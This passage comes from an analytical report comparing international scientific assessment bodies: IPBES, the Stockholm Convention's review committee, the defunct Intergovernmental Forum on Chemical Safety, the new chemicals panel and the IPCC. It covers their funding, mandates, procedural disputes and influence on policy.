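The record within countries is patchier. Stott and colleagues report that Japan's government cites IPBES assessments when its cabinet approves the national biodiversity strategy, that South Korea's National Institute of Ecology turns findings into projects for ministries, and that the Democratic Republic of the Congo has set up its own national platform. But the reviewers found uptake uneven, and in February 2026 the Latin American and Caribbean members called uptake one of the platform's "greatest challenges" and asked for shorter summaries in simpler language.

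A lack of money explains some of this. Many of the officials whom governments name as their contact points for IPBES have neither the time nor the staff to work out what a global report means for their country. The small unit that supports policy-makers normally arranges one meeting with them per assessment, which the reviewers thought might not be enough. More money would pay for regional summaries, translations and support units that stay open longer.

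The platform produced its most influential report, the Global Assessment, in its leanest years. Authors began work on it before the 2017 dispute and wrote much of it under the "survival" budget. The platform had much more money when governments approved the later reports on wild species and invasive species, yet neither has had a comparable effect. The comparison is not exact, because the Global Assessment was broader and a treaty negotiation was about to start, but it suggests that the report's influence did not depend on a large budget.

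The convention has to put the platform's reports on its agenda, while national governments do not. The reports and the budget behind them are the same, but uptake is stronger in the convention, which suggests that the lack of a duty to respond limits uptake. The comparison is not conclusive either, because most people who attend the convention's meetings are environment officials who already care about biodiversity. The most important decisions often belong to ministries of agriculture, trade and finance. A treaty decision also does not guarantee action at home, since the parties did not fully meet any of the twenty targets they had set for 2020.

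Opposition from economic interests is a third explanation, and the plenary of December 2024 offers some evidence for it. Negotiators had 16 hours to approve the summary of the report on biodiversity, water, food and health, and needed about twice that, largely because of wording on food production and trade. Brazil then reopened the agreed summary of the report on transformative change. It objected to a passage on regulating global supply chains, among other things, and won four changes. It also asked that the record state that nothing in the summary altered obligations under trade law. This resistance suggests that governments worry others will use the summaries against them.

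A duty to respond would cost the platform very little. Parties to the convention already submit national reports, and they could agree to use them to explain what they had done about each assessment and why. But governments would then have even more reason to weaken a summary before approving it. The ozone panels avoid this problem because their experts, not delegates, decide the final text. IPBES's members have never shown any wish to give up their power to approve summaries.

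## Narrow committees and broad forums: chemicals

IPBES's members can approve a report and then do nothing about it. But when the expert committee of the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on toxic chemicals, recommends a chemical for control, the parties must decide whether to add it to the treaty. By the end of 2025 they had added all 25 chemicals, or groups of related chemicals, that the committee had recommended.

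Two other chemicals bodies had much broader remits but achieved much less. The Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety discussed almost any problem with chemicals from 1994 until it suspended its work in 2009. Governments created the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in June 2025, and by early December 2026 it had not finished its first session.

### A committee with one job

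The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, carbon-based chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel long distances. It initially covered twelve, including the insecticide DDT. In 2005 the parties set up the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee to advise them on adding others. Governments appoint its 31 members as experts for four years: eight each from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, seven from western Europe and other rich countries, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from eastern Europe. Many of them work for ministries or regulators. Companies, campaign groups and states outside the treaty, such as the United States, can attend and submit data but cannot vote.

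The committee can review only chemicals that a party to the treaty nominates. It first screens each one against criteria in the treaty. A chemical counts as persistent if it has a half-life of more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment. It counts as accumulating if its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the water around them. The nominating party also needs evidence that the chemical travels long distances and does harm.

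If the chemical passes, the committee collects information from parties and observers and writes a *risk profile*, in which it judges whether the chemical is likely to cause harm serious enough to warrant global action. Under the treaty, the committee may not stop at this point merely because full scientific certainty is lacking. It then writes a *risk management evaluation*, covering substitutes, costs and the likely effects of different controls. On that basis it recommends elimination, restriction or limits on accidental releases, with or without exemptions.

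The committee tries to reach consensus but can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can add a chemical with the support of three-quarters of those voting. A party can opt out of a new listing within a year, and several, including China and India, are bound only by the listings they separately accept.

### PFOS, from nomination to listing

Sweden nominated perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS) in 2005. Manufacturers used it in firefighting foam and to make carpets and clothing resist stains. The American company 3M, the largest producer, had announced in 2000 that it would stop making it.

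The committee screened PFOS at its first meeting, in November 2005. PFOS is one of the most persistent chemicals that industry has made, and tests had found no natural conditions under which it broke down. But its concentrations in the fish that scientists had tested were only around 3,000 times those in the water, below the accumulation threshold of 5,000. The treaty's drafters had in mind chemicals that collect in fat, whereas PFOS binds to proteins in the blood and liver. Because the threshold alone would have excluded PFOS, the committee relied on a clause that admits other evidence of accumulation, and pointed to high levels in polar bears and other predators.

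The committee adopted the risk profile in November 2006 and the risk management evaluation a year later. It then spent most of another year working out which uses still had no substitute. The parties listed PFOS in May 2009, almost four years after the nomination, but they restricted it rather than eliminating it. They let eight uses continue with no end date, including firefighting foam, semiconductor production and baits for leaf-cutting ants. About a dozen others, including carpets, textiles and paper, received temporary exemptions, although companies in richer countries already sold substitutes for these. In 2019 the parties withdrew most of the permissions, leaving ant baits as the only use with no end date.

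The listing changed little in Sweden, because the European Union had already agreed in 2006 to ban most uses. It mattered more in China, where manufacturers had expanded production after 3M withdrew. China accepted the restriction with effect from 2014. China might eventually have acted alone, but it would probably have moved more slowly without the treaty's date and list of permitted uses.

### The committee's record

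The table counts the chemicals, or groups of related chemicals, that the parties have added on the committee's recommendation.

| Year | Added | Of these, with exemptions or permitted uses | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9 | 4 | PFOS |
| 2011 | 1 | 1 | Endosulfan, an insecticide |
| 2013 | 1 | 1 | HBCD, a flame retardant in insulation foam |
| 2015 | 3 | 2 | Pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative |
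| 2017 | 2 | 2 | Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, used in metalworking |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | PFOA, used to make non-stick coatings |
| 2022 | 1 | 0 | PFHxS, a relative of PFOS |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 | Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide |
| Total | 25 | 16 | |

The longest delays came before the committee made a recommendation. The EU nominated short-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2006, but members disagreed about the risk profile for years, and the parties could not list them until 2017. Most chemicals have taken three or four years. Once they have a recommendation, the parties usually act at their next meeting. For hexachlorobutadiene, an industrial by-product, they acted only partly on the committee's recommendation. They banned its deliberate production and use in 2015 but did not act on its advice about accidental releases until 2017.

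Exemptions weakened the listings more than delay did. The parties let some use continue in 16 of 25 cases. The committee often proposes exemptions itself, so they do not always depart from its advice. For decaBDE, a flame retardant, it suggested exempting some spare parts for cars and aircraft. The parties also allowed decaBDE in building insulation, some textiles and the plastic parts of heating appliances. A simple count of adopted recommendations would treat this as a success, even though the decision was much looser than the advice.

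The endosulfan case suggests that the committee's perfect score does not come from recommending only what governments are ready to accept. India, a leading producer, opposed the nomination throughout, and the committee had to vote to move it forward. The parties listed endosulfan in 2011, with exemptions for a long list of crops. In 2015 they listed pentachlorophenol by a vote after India objected.

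Caution probably has more effect on what governments nominate. All 25 nominations came from Britain, Canada, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland, or the EU and its members. Mexico, which nominated the insecticide lindane and two by-products of making it, is the only developing country among them. A nomination requires a file of evidence that few ministries have the resources to compile, and governments tend to nominate chemicals they have already restricted at home. The committee therefore has influence mostly by spreading controls from the countries that adopted them first to other countries.

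The committee has succeeded partly because the parties to the Stockholm Convention can vote on whether to add a chemical. The neighbouring Rotterdam Convention has the same secretariat and a similar expert committee, but its parties can add a chemical only by consensus. Listing has milder effects there, since it does not ban the chemical and only requires exporters to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept it. Yet a few states with an interest in asbestos have blocked the listing of its most common form, chrysotile, at meeting after meeting since 2006, against its expert committee's advice. They would almost certainly have lost a vote under the Stockholm rule.

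The Stockholm committee is also cheap to run. The convention's core budget is roughly $6 million a year, which the parties share by an agreed scale. The committee's main costs are one meeting a year, interpretation, translation and travel for members from poorer countries, which probably come to well under $1 million. Members draft the documents unpaid between meetings, and nominating governments pay for the initial evidence. A wider remit would cost more, and the Forum's history suggests it would not bring the committee any closer to a decision.

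### A forum for everything

The parties to the Stockholm Convention met in Geneva in the week of 4 May 2009 and added PFOS to the chemicals listed under the convention. The following week, delegates from over 150 governments met there for a broader conference on chemicals and declined to make the Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety part of that conference. The Forum stopped work six weeks later.

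Governments had asked for the Forum at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. UNEP, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization convened it in Stockholm in April 1994. Its remit covered risk assessment, labelling, information exchange, risk reduction, illegal trade and help for national authorities. Companies, trade unions and campaign groups took part on an equal footing with governments. WHO hosted a small secretariat, and donors paid voluntarily into a trust fund.

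The Forum was not strictly an assessment body, because although its papers and statements drew on science, it had no settled procedure for choosing authors and reviewing drafts, and no government had to respond to them. It could take up problems that no other body wanted to handle, such as manufactured nanomaterials and the trade in lead and cadmium. Its greatest achievement was the list of priorities for chemical safety that it agreed in Brazil in 2000. Two years later, at the World Summit in Johannesburg, governments resolved to use those priorities in developing a new global framework.

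They adopted the result, the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management (SAICM), in Dubai in February 2006. SAICM replaced the Forum, which had helped to create it. It had its own conference, secretariat and fund, and was open to the same mix of participants as the Forum.

In September 2008 the Forum met in Dakar to decide its future. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 September 2008* (2008) describes three options: staying independent, becoming a session within each SAICM conference, or becoming a subsidiary body of the conference. Most of the developed countries present preferred a merger, and some major donors considered the Forum financially and politically unsustainable as it was. Most developing countries wanted it to stay independent, and Argentina's delegate objected to "killing the mother to feed the baby". These countries feared that a larger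 body would not give them the hearing they had in the Forum.

Only 70 governments attended the meeting. The United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and some Nordic states stayed away. The executive secretary presented a forecast showing the trust fund in deficit, though she added that the secretariat seldom spent the maximum allowed. Germany and Slovenia promised money, and Switzerland said it would support the Forum until the next SAICM conference, in May 2009. Delegates agreed to ask that conference to adopt the Forum as an advisory body, and Switzerland promised to do everything possible to win its approval.

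Eight months later Switzerland led a push in the opposite direction. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2009* (2009), the Swiss delegate praised the Forum's work but said it was time to "cut the tie between the parent and the child", and proposed that the conference set up its own working group. The EU, the United States, Canada, Australia and the chemical industry's association agreed. Senegal, India, Argentina, Iran, Thailand, Tanzania and others wanted to keep the Forum. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, said the Forum would not survive without donors' support and urged delegates to accept the Swiss plan.

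The conference resolved not to integrate the Forum "at this time", a phrase delegates added after Brazil asked them not to rule out integration completely. On 24 June the Forum's standing committee suspended its work for the foreseeable future. IISD reports that the committee cited both the conference's refusal and the Forum's finances. The committee asked WHO to keep the website online and left open the possibility of resuming work if enough money became available.

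### Lack of money or loss of a role?

The order of events suggests that the Forum's loss of a role came before its funding problems. Delegates had been discussing the Forum's place since 2003. In September 2006, seven months after governments adopted SAICM, the delegates set up a group to plan the Forum's future. Donors may already have been cutting their contributions by then, but the forecast deficit dates from 2008, when governments had a newer place to discuss the same subjects.

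Donors still had money for chemicals work. At the conference that rejected the Forum's bid, governments approved an indicative budget of about $7.3 million for SAICM's secretariat and activities in 2010–2012. It covered two new posts and a meeting of the new working group, which took the role the Forum had wanted. The EU said it had provided 80 per cent of the SAICM secretariat's funding.

Some evidence supports the opposite view. The SAICM conference noted that few donors contributed, and Switzerland had described SAICM as struggling. Governments with limited budgets could reasonably decide to pay for one body instead of two. Tanzania's delegate said the Forum had asked to join the conference partly because it needed money to do its work.

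The two causes were closely connected, but lack of money was the more immediate and less fundamental one. A large gift in 2009 would have paid for further meetings, but it would not have brought back the governments that had moved their business to SAICM or given anyone a reason to wait for the Forum's conclusions before acting. The Forum was still useful to the developing countries that used it to question industry and richer governments directly, but those countries did not provide most of its money. A body that depends on voluntary contributions can therefore close while many of its members still want it.

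There were also two calls at the 2009 conference for something more like the IPCC. Maria Bohn, speaking for the Swedish diplomat who had chaired SAICM's negotiations, wanted UNEP and WHO to set up an international chemicals panel. A network of scientists, the International Panel on Chemical Pollution, supported a similar idea. Governments agreed to create such a panel only in 2022 and established it in June 2025.

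### A panel without rules

The UN Environment Assembly, the meeting of all UN members that oversees UNEP, asked a working group in 2022 to design the chemicals panel by the end of 2024. The group failed to agree in Geneva in June 2024 and finished a year later in Punta del Este, Uruguay. It left the panel with a founding document and draft rules of procedure, three of which governments had settled. They would decide matters of substance by consensus and matters of procedure by vote, and they could change the rules only by consensus.

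The panel's first plenary met in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026. The United States, which had announced its withdrawal from IPBES a month earlier, joined the panel during the session. Members were to adopt the rules, elect a chair and a Bureau, choose a home for the secretariat and set up a trust fund. They elected only the chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, and the Bureau members for four of the five UN regions, and did not adopt an agenda.

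Until the plenary adopted its rules, it had no agreed way to vote, even on the rules themselves, so it could act only when nobody objected. UNEP proposed temporarily using the Environment Assembly's rules, but members agreed to use only the one on elections, and only for uncontested posts.

The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026) names Czechia, Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Russia as candidates for the contested eastern European seats. The Assembly's rules would have allowed a vote, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Russia firmly opposed one that its nominee might lose. Borrowing the rules could therefore have kept Russia off the Bureau, and Russia lost little by blocking them.

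On the fourth day Colombia moved that the panel apply all of the Assembly's rules, for that session only and until it had its own. Many members supported the motion because it would have let them decide on the fund, the secretariat and work between sessions. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific region, opposed it, as did Russia, Brazil, Argentina, Mauritius and several others. Opponents argued that the panel should be independent and finish its own rules before doing anything else. The chair ruled that the plenary would consider the motion, which set off a series of loud points of order. Two rounds of consultation failed to settle the matter, and Colombia suspended the motion the next day.

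The Council of the European Union's report blames "a small group of countries" that refused to make progress on anything before the rules were complete. This describes the first days better than the fight over Colombia's motion, when the opposition included the spokesman for a whole region. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysts could not tell whether the resistance came from geopolitics, economic interests or a wish to hold back research on pollution.

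Some disputes were about the kind of body the panel should be. Members who wanted yearly plenaries, with extra sessions when necessary, argued that new chemicals appear too quickly for less frequent meetings. Others preferred to meet every two years, to leave time for work in between and to match the schedules of some chemicals treaties. Two delegations wanted the option of private meetings, which others thought indefensible for a scientific panel. One member wanted heads of state or foreign ministers to sign delegates' credentials. Delegates exchanged only general views on the expert committee that is to supply the panel's science.

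By Friday members had agreed on fewer than half of the rules. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported 12 of 50 agreed, while the Council of the European Union counted 21 of 52 as provisionally agreed.

Álvarez had faced a similar problem in 2009, when he chaired the talks on rules at the SAICM conference that turned away the Forum. Delegates there also disagreed about how to take decisions, but they worked under rules borrowed from an earlier negotiation, then adopted their own and left the disputed paragraph open. In 2026 the panel's members had already agreed how to take decisions but disagreed about most of the other rules, and they would not begin with an incomplete set. The main difference was how far delegates trusted one another, since they would accept incomplete rules only if they didn't expect opponents to exploit the gaps.

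### The dispute over the trust fund

On the last day of the session, Russia itself proposed a contact group on the fund. The group's co-facilitator, Přemysl Štěpánek of Czechia, presented a short draft that asked UNEP to establish the fund, invited contributions and required the secretariat to report on spending. A regional group wanted the text to refer to the financial paragraphs of the founding document, and everyone agreed.

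Members then split over whether UNEP's financial rules could govern the money, because the founding document prohibits conditions on contributions. Those who rejected UNEP's rules had a serious concern, since a few rich governments will probably provide most of the money, as they do for IPBES, and a donor that can attach conditions can steer a panel towards some chemicals and away from others.

One delegate argued for UNEP's rules because some rules have to apply while the panel has none of its own. UNEP runs the interim secretariat, and a UN organisation cannot hold money without financial regulations. The delay also keeps the panel from receiving contributions for its own programme, because it has no fund.

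The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because a host's rules mainly govern how staff handle, spend and account for money, while a ban on conditions governs which money the panel may accept. IPBES has had both for years. UNEP holds its fund, and IPBES's own financial procedures bar donors from using contributions to direct its work, although they allow extra gifts for activities that the plenary has approved. The chemicals panel could do the same by telling UNEP to refuse conditional gifts until the panel has its own financial rules. The fear still has some basis, because the exception for extra gifts gives donors a little room to favour projects they like.

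As a last attempt, the chair proposed a single paragraph that created the fund and cited the founding document. This avoided the dispute over UNEP's financial rules, but the plenary would have had to adopt the paragraph under the Environment Assembly's rules of procedure. Russia, Saudi Arabia and India refused, saying that the position lacked clarity and transparency. The fund had first failed over the handling of money, which concerned donors, but this second dispute was over how to take decisions and did not involve donors.

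Members also could not agree whether to put the secretariat in Nairobi or Geneva. Nairobi has UNEP's headquarters, the interim secretariat and lower costs, which matter while the UN is short of cash. Geneva has WHO and the secretariats of the main chemicals treaties. Both cases are good, and a simple majority vote could have settled the choice, but members rejected a proposed rule that would have allowed one.

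### Since February

The plenary left the Bureau to choose a date for resuming the session. By early December 2026, ten months later, the session had not resumed.

Álvarez convened an informal meeting on the draft rules in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October. The United Nations (2026) let members and the EU nominate up to two experts each, and asked for people who knew how science panels or rules of procedure work. The Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026) reports that 145 people from 90 members and the EU attended. The interim secretariat published the results on 11 November, including a paper by the chair and a comparison of the new draft with February's. It planned an online briefing for 14 December to explain them and set out the steps towards the resumed session. The Bangkok meeting could not adopt anything, so the rules still need the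 plenary's approval.

The panel's trust fund has not been set up, so it has received no contributions. UNEP is providing the interim secretariat under arrangements that governments agreed in June 2025. These covered the Bangkok meeting and, if funds allowed, travel for one delegate from each eligible developing country.

### Three ways of failing

A body may publish little because it lacks money, because it lacks a role or because its members cannot agree to start work. These problems may look alike from outside, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what a large donation would change.

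| What is missing | Example | Effect of a large gift | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | IPBES in 2017, when three planned reports could not start | The reports start | More regular donors, or contributions set by an agreed scale |
| A role | The Forum after 2006 | More meetings, with little effect on decisions taken elsewhere | A decision for which governments need the body's advice |
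| Agreement to begin | The chemicals panel since February 2026 | More preparatory talks | Temporary rules, or a way to outvote the last objectors |

Lack of money is the easiest of the three problems to see, because it appears in accounts and forecasts, but it can result from a deeper problem. Paying off the Forum's deficit would not have fixed the cause. The Stockholm committee is protected against all three problems. The parties share its costs by an agreed scale, no listing can go ahead without its advice, and a majority can outvote a few objectors. Its narrow remit helped governments to accept these arrangements, because they knew in advance roughly what kind of chemical it could bring them. They would be much less likely to give a panel on all chemicals, waste and pollution the same power over their decisions.

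Governments adopted a successor to SAICM, the Global Framework on Chemicals, in Bonn in September 2023, with 28 targets. A group of its members had met eight times by March 2026 to work out how to measure progress. The data the group needs on production, exposure and health are scarce and uneven, according to the Geneva Environment Network. A scientific panel could help with this problem, but the framework's members cannot wait for one because many of their targets fall due in 2030. One observer in Geneva thought that the panel might "very ambitiously" deliver its first assessments that year.

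## Unpaid experts and borrowed staff

The Stockholm committee's members draft its documents without pay. Every assessment body depends on in-kind support like this, and most of it never appears in the body's accounts. This support includes the rooms that agencies and companies lend the ozone panels and the half of each IPBES support unit that its host pays for, but the largest part is experts' time. A university, ministry or company pays the expert's salary while the expert spends part of the working week, and often evenings, writing a report for governments.

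The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses unpaid experts and borrowed staff on the largest scale, and later bodies, especially IPBES, copied much of its model. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP founded the IPCC, and its member governments elect its leaders and approve its budget and summaries.

### A small office and eight hosts

The IPCC's secretariat works from WMO's building in Geneva. An IPCC budget paper (2025) puts the cost of established posts at CHF 2.5 million for 2026, which probably pays for about a dozen people. WMO pays the head of the secretariat, UNEP pays the deputy, and China has lent a junior officer.

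Most of the staff who help the authors work elsewhere. The IPCC has three working groups, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions, and a task force on how countries should count their emissions. Each of the four has two co-chairs, usually one from a richer country and one from a developing country, whose governments provide its technical support unit. In the current report cycle, France and China host the staff for physical science, the Netherlands and Singapore for impacts, the United States and Malaysia for emissions cuts, and Japan and Pakistan for the task force. Governments elect new co-chairs for each cycle, so most units close after five to seven years and new hosts must recruit and train new staff.

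Japan pays for its task force staff through the IPCC's accounts, so its payments give an idea of what a support unit costs. In 2024 it paid CHF 990,930. If each of the four groups needs about as much, governments spend roughly CHF 4 million a year on support units, compared with the CHF 6.9 million the trust fund spent in 2025.

Cash contributions are a poor measure of who supports the IPCC. China contributed CHF 285,320 in cash from 1989 to mid-2025, less than Sweden gave in the three years to 2024. But China also co-hosts a support unit and paid for the venue of a full session in Hangzhou in February 2025.

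In-kind support can also become a cash cost. WMO used to provide more of the secretariat's administrative services free of charge, but for 2026 it moved part of the cost to the trust fund, which added CHF 300,000 to the budget.

### A budget that donors need not meet

The trust fund depends on voluntary contributions. The secretariat proposed a budget of CHF 12.06 million for 2026, and governments approved the year's budget in Lima in October 2025. About 45 per cent of the proposal, or CHF 5.5 million, was for 1,367 trips by participants from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states). Richer countries pay for their own delegates and authors.

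As at IPBES, the governments that approve the IPCC's budget do not have to pay for it. In 2025 they and other donors gave CHF 3.8 million, and the fund's balance fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. In June 2026 the deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, told climate negotiators in Bonn that the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year, the Pacific Islands News Association reported. If the approved budget was close to the proposed one, the IPCC had received about CHF 2.3 million.

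The figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because many donors pay late in the year. At the end of June 2025, the IPCC had received 11 per cent of that year's budget. The secretariat also spends less than governments allow, and it expected to need about CHF 8.8 million in 2026. But in March 2026 the IPCC still forecast that the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, before the current cycle finished, if donors kept giving CHF 3.8 million a year and spending followed its plans.

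The more immediate danger came from a disagreement about deadlines. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three working groups to report in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya, among others, want more time. Each side objected to budgets that seemed to favour the other's timetable, and in October 2026 a session in Addis Ababa ended without a budget for 2027. The secretariat may not spend money without an approved budget, so from January it could not have used the millions it already held for authors' meetings. One meeting of the impacts group's authors costs about CHF 608,000.

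Governments met again online in early December and agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called a "severe compromise" (Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, 2026). In the spring, when the problem was only a shortage of cash, Skea had said he felt no "existential angst", but by December he was calling the situation existential. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, told Le Figaro that the IPCC could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions" (quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Governments deferred talks on the AR7 timetable to the next session, in Singapore in March 2027.

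### What the time is worth

More than 600 scientists work on IPCC reports as volunteers, according to FWCC (2025), a Quaker organisation that observes the sessions. Published estimates of their hours are vague. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that authors volunteer "hundreds of hours", without giving a method or specifying whether the figure is per year or per assessment cycle.

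The value of the authors' time can only be estimated as a range. The figures in the table are based on 600 authors whose work is spread over four years. The employer's cost is taken as $70 an hour, or about $120,000 for a working year of 1,700 hours.

| Hours per author over the cycle | Total hours | Value of the time | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180,000 | $12.6 million | $3.2 million |
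| 600 | 360,000 | $25.2 million | $6.3 million |
| 1,200 | 720,000 | $50.4 million | $12.6 million |

The highest figure is a little less than one day a week for four years, which is plausible for the people who run chapters. The trust fund spent a little over $8 million in 2025. On the middle assumption, the authors' time and the four support units are together worth more than that.

The estimate could be too high or too low. A rate of $70 an hour is too high for many countries, and about half of the authors chosen in August 2025 came from developing countries or economies in transition. But the total excludes the outside scientists who review drafts, the contributors who write a few paragraphs each, and the officials who prepare their governments' comments.

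### Who can afford to volunteer

Volunteer authors have limited time, and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a lead author at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, told Inside Climate News that the reports were expanding in scope and becoming more demanding to produce. The dispute over dates makes this worse, because authors cannot plan teaching, fieldwork or family life until the deadlines are set. In October, governments had options ranging from finishing all three reports by September 2028 to finishing the last in July 2029 (Bomzan 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). In November, IPCC scientists warned about both funding and the timetable in an open letter (Berwyn 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

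Countries that want later deadlines also use fatigue as a bargaining point, arguing that more time would ease the burden of reviewing drafts and allow wider participation (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The argument has merit, since the authors started work only after their selection in August 2025. It also suits any government that would prefer the 2028 review to go ahead without the reports. The AI panel has forty members and a report due every year, so it will be less able to spread out the work.

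Unpaid work is harder for some researchers to take on than for others. A professor at a well-funded university can often hand over some teaching and rely on assistants and a good library. A researcher in a small department may have none of these, and may need consulting income that IPCC work leaves less time to earn. The IPCC has improved its selection, raising the share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition from 44 per cent in the last cycle to about half in this one. But this category includes China and Brazil as well as Chad, and being selected does not give an author time to write. Schleussner said that uncertainty about dates could shut out researchers from the global South in particular.

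Governments take part unequally too. Only 90 member countries, fewer than half of the total, sent delegates to Lima, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026). The IPCC calculated that if it met only online from 2027 and stopped translating its reports, it would need about CHF 3 million a year, which its present income would cover. But the online session in December showed how this would reduce participation. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten had been able to join. Nearly half of the budget goes on travel for people from poorer countries, so deep cuts fall mainly on them.

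Employers may also have a stake in what a report concludes. The IPCC requires authors to disclose their interests, and its budget includes CHF 15,000 a year for outside advice on conflicts of interest. These rules can deal with an oil company engineer who wants to write about carbon capture, but they are less useful when the employer is a government that stops supporting the assessment.

### When the United States stopped

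In February 2025 the Trump administration stopped the American delegation from travelling to the IPCC session in Hangzhou. Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of the working group on emissions cuts, could not go either. NASA ended the contract for the American staff of the working group's support unit, and in March it closed the chief scientist's office. The American withdrawal announced in January 2026 covered both the IPCC and IPBES.

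The IPCC coped best with the loss of staff because the working group had a second host. Malaysia's half of the unit carried on, and the secretariat added CHF 904,508 to the 2025 budget to support it. Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden had earmarked money for this purpose, as had the United States in 2023 and 2024. Some of this support therefore predated the American decision. By June 2026 the group, like the other two, was working on a first draft.

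Organisations can also nominate experts, as at IPBES, which gave American scientists another way to take part. Universities with observer status formed an alliance, hosted by the American Geophysical Union, to nominate Americans. Skea said in spring 2026 that about 50 American authors and reviewers were taking part. The trust fund does not pay for their travel, which federal agencies used to cover, so they need money from universities or foundations.

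Nobody replaced the United States' missing contributions in 2025. The country had provided about 30 per cent of general contributions since 1989. It had stopped paying once before, in 2017, but the response then was very different.

| Year | United States | All other donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHF 1.96 million | CHF 2.42 million |
| 2017 | nothing | CHF 4.62 million |
| 2024 | CHF 1.45 million | CHF 3.84 million |
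| 2025 | nothing by 30 June | about CHF 3.8 million |

The last figure assumes that the United States also gave nothing in the second half of 2025. About CHF 0.8 million of the 2017 total arrived in later years, but even without that money the other donors gave over 50% more than in 2016. In November 2017 President Macron promised that Europe would cover the missing American money, and France recorded CHF 5.5 million in 2018, most of it spread over four years. In 2025 the other donors gave almost exactly as much as in 2024. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who studies the IPCC, pointed out that five or six countries could fill the gap with less than half a million dollars each. Governments that were cutting aid and raising defence spending evidently had other priorities, although the sum is tiny compared with either budget.

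### Why not pay the authors?

The IPCC's critics have long accused it of exaggerating climate change, and the accusation is easier to answer because IPCC authors earn nothing from the reports. Critics can still say that climate scientists benefit from research grants, or that being an author helps their careers. But the charge is much weaker than it would be against staff whose next contract depended on how the last report was received. Salaries would also give more power to whoever funded them.

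The model is also meant to involve governments. A ministry that has nominated a scientist, released an official to review drafts and sent a delegation to approve the summary has less reason to dismiss the result. FWCC describes governments' adoption of the summaries as a "line of accountability". But few governments had nominated more authors, given more money or hosted more staff than the United States, and a new administration abandoned all of it within weeks. The scientists' own commitment did not depend on the government's, and it survived. A body with paid authors would probably have lost more, since a fall in contributions would have left it with fewer authors as well as fewer meetings.

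One compromise is to pay only the people whom unpaid work excludes. The IPCC already does this in a small way, by offering co-chairs CHF 50,000 a year if they ask for it. Giving CHF 10,000 a year to each of about 300 authors from developing countries and economies in transition would cost CHF 3 million a year, nearly as much as all donors gave the IPCC in 2025.

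## Which budget and mandate features went with influence

The accounts of expert bodies, like the IPCC's, show only part of what the bodies cost to run, so any comparison of budgets with influence relies on incomplete figures. The table covers six bodies from the four fields. It omits the IPCC because tracing its effect on climate policy would need a separate history. An asterisk marks an entry that is not directly comparable with the others in its column.

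| Body | Yearly cash | Type of funding | Who pays | Paid staff | Who asks the questions | Must governments respond? | Record of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | $0.4 million* | Assessed | All the treaty's parties | None of their own* | The parties | They must review the controls but need not change them | Strong on controls, weak on the size of the fund |
| ICES | No comparable total* | Members' contributions and customers' fees | 20 members and a few customers | Several dozen | Customers, mostly every year | No, but they have to set a catch limit | Growing on EU limits, limited on mackerel |
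| IPBES | $7–8 million | Voluntary | About 20 of 153 members | 20, plus support units* | Governments and treaty bodies | No | Clear uptake in the biodiversity convention, patchy within countries |
| Stockholm review committee | Under $1 million* | Assessed | All the treaty's parties | None of its own* | Any party that nominates a chemical | Yes, the parties must decide | Strong: 25 of 25 chemicals listed, 16 with exemptions |
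| Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety (1994–2009) | Small, no firm figure* | Voluntary | A few donors | A small office at WHO | Its own participants | No | One lasting success, the priorities of 2000 |
| Chemicals panel (since 2025) | No fund yet* | Voluntary | Nobody yet | Interim staff from UNEP | No work programme yet | No | Too early to judge |

The cash column is the least reliable. The figures for the ozone panels and the Stockholm committee cover little more than travel and meetings, because both rely on their treaty's secretariat. IPBES has no treaty behind it, so its $7–8 million also pays for an office, plenaries and half the cost of the support units. Including the whole treaty budget raises the ozone figure to about $5.5 million and the Stockholm figure to about $6 million. Those sums pay for much besides assessment, so a fair figure lies in between. Bigger budgets did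 not go with stronger records on either basis. The two bodies with the strongest records have the lowest direct costs, and when treaty budgets are included, three bodies with roughly equal budgets have very different records.

The last column rests on judgement because there is no common unit for comparing what these bodies achieve. The Stockholm committee gets chemicals onto a list, while IPBES gives negotiators facts that are hard to dispute.

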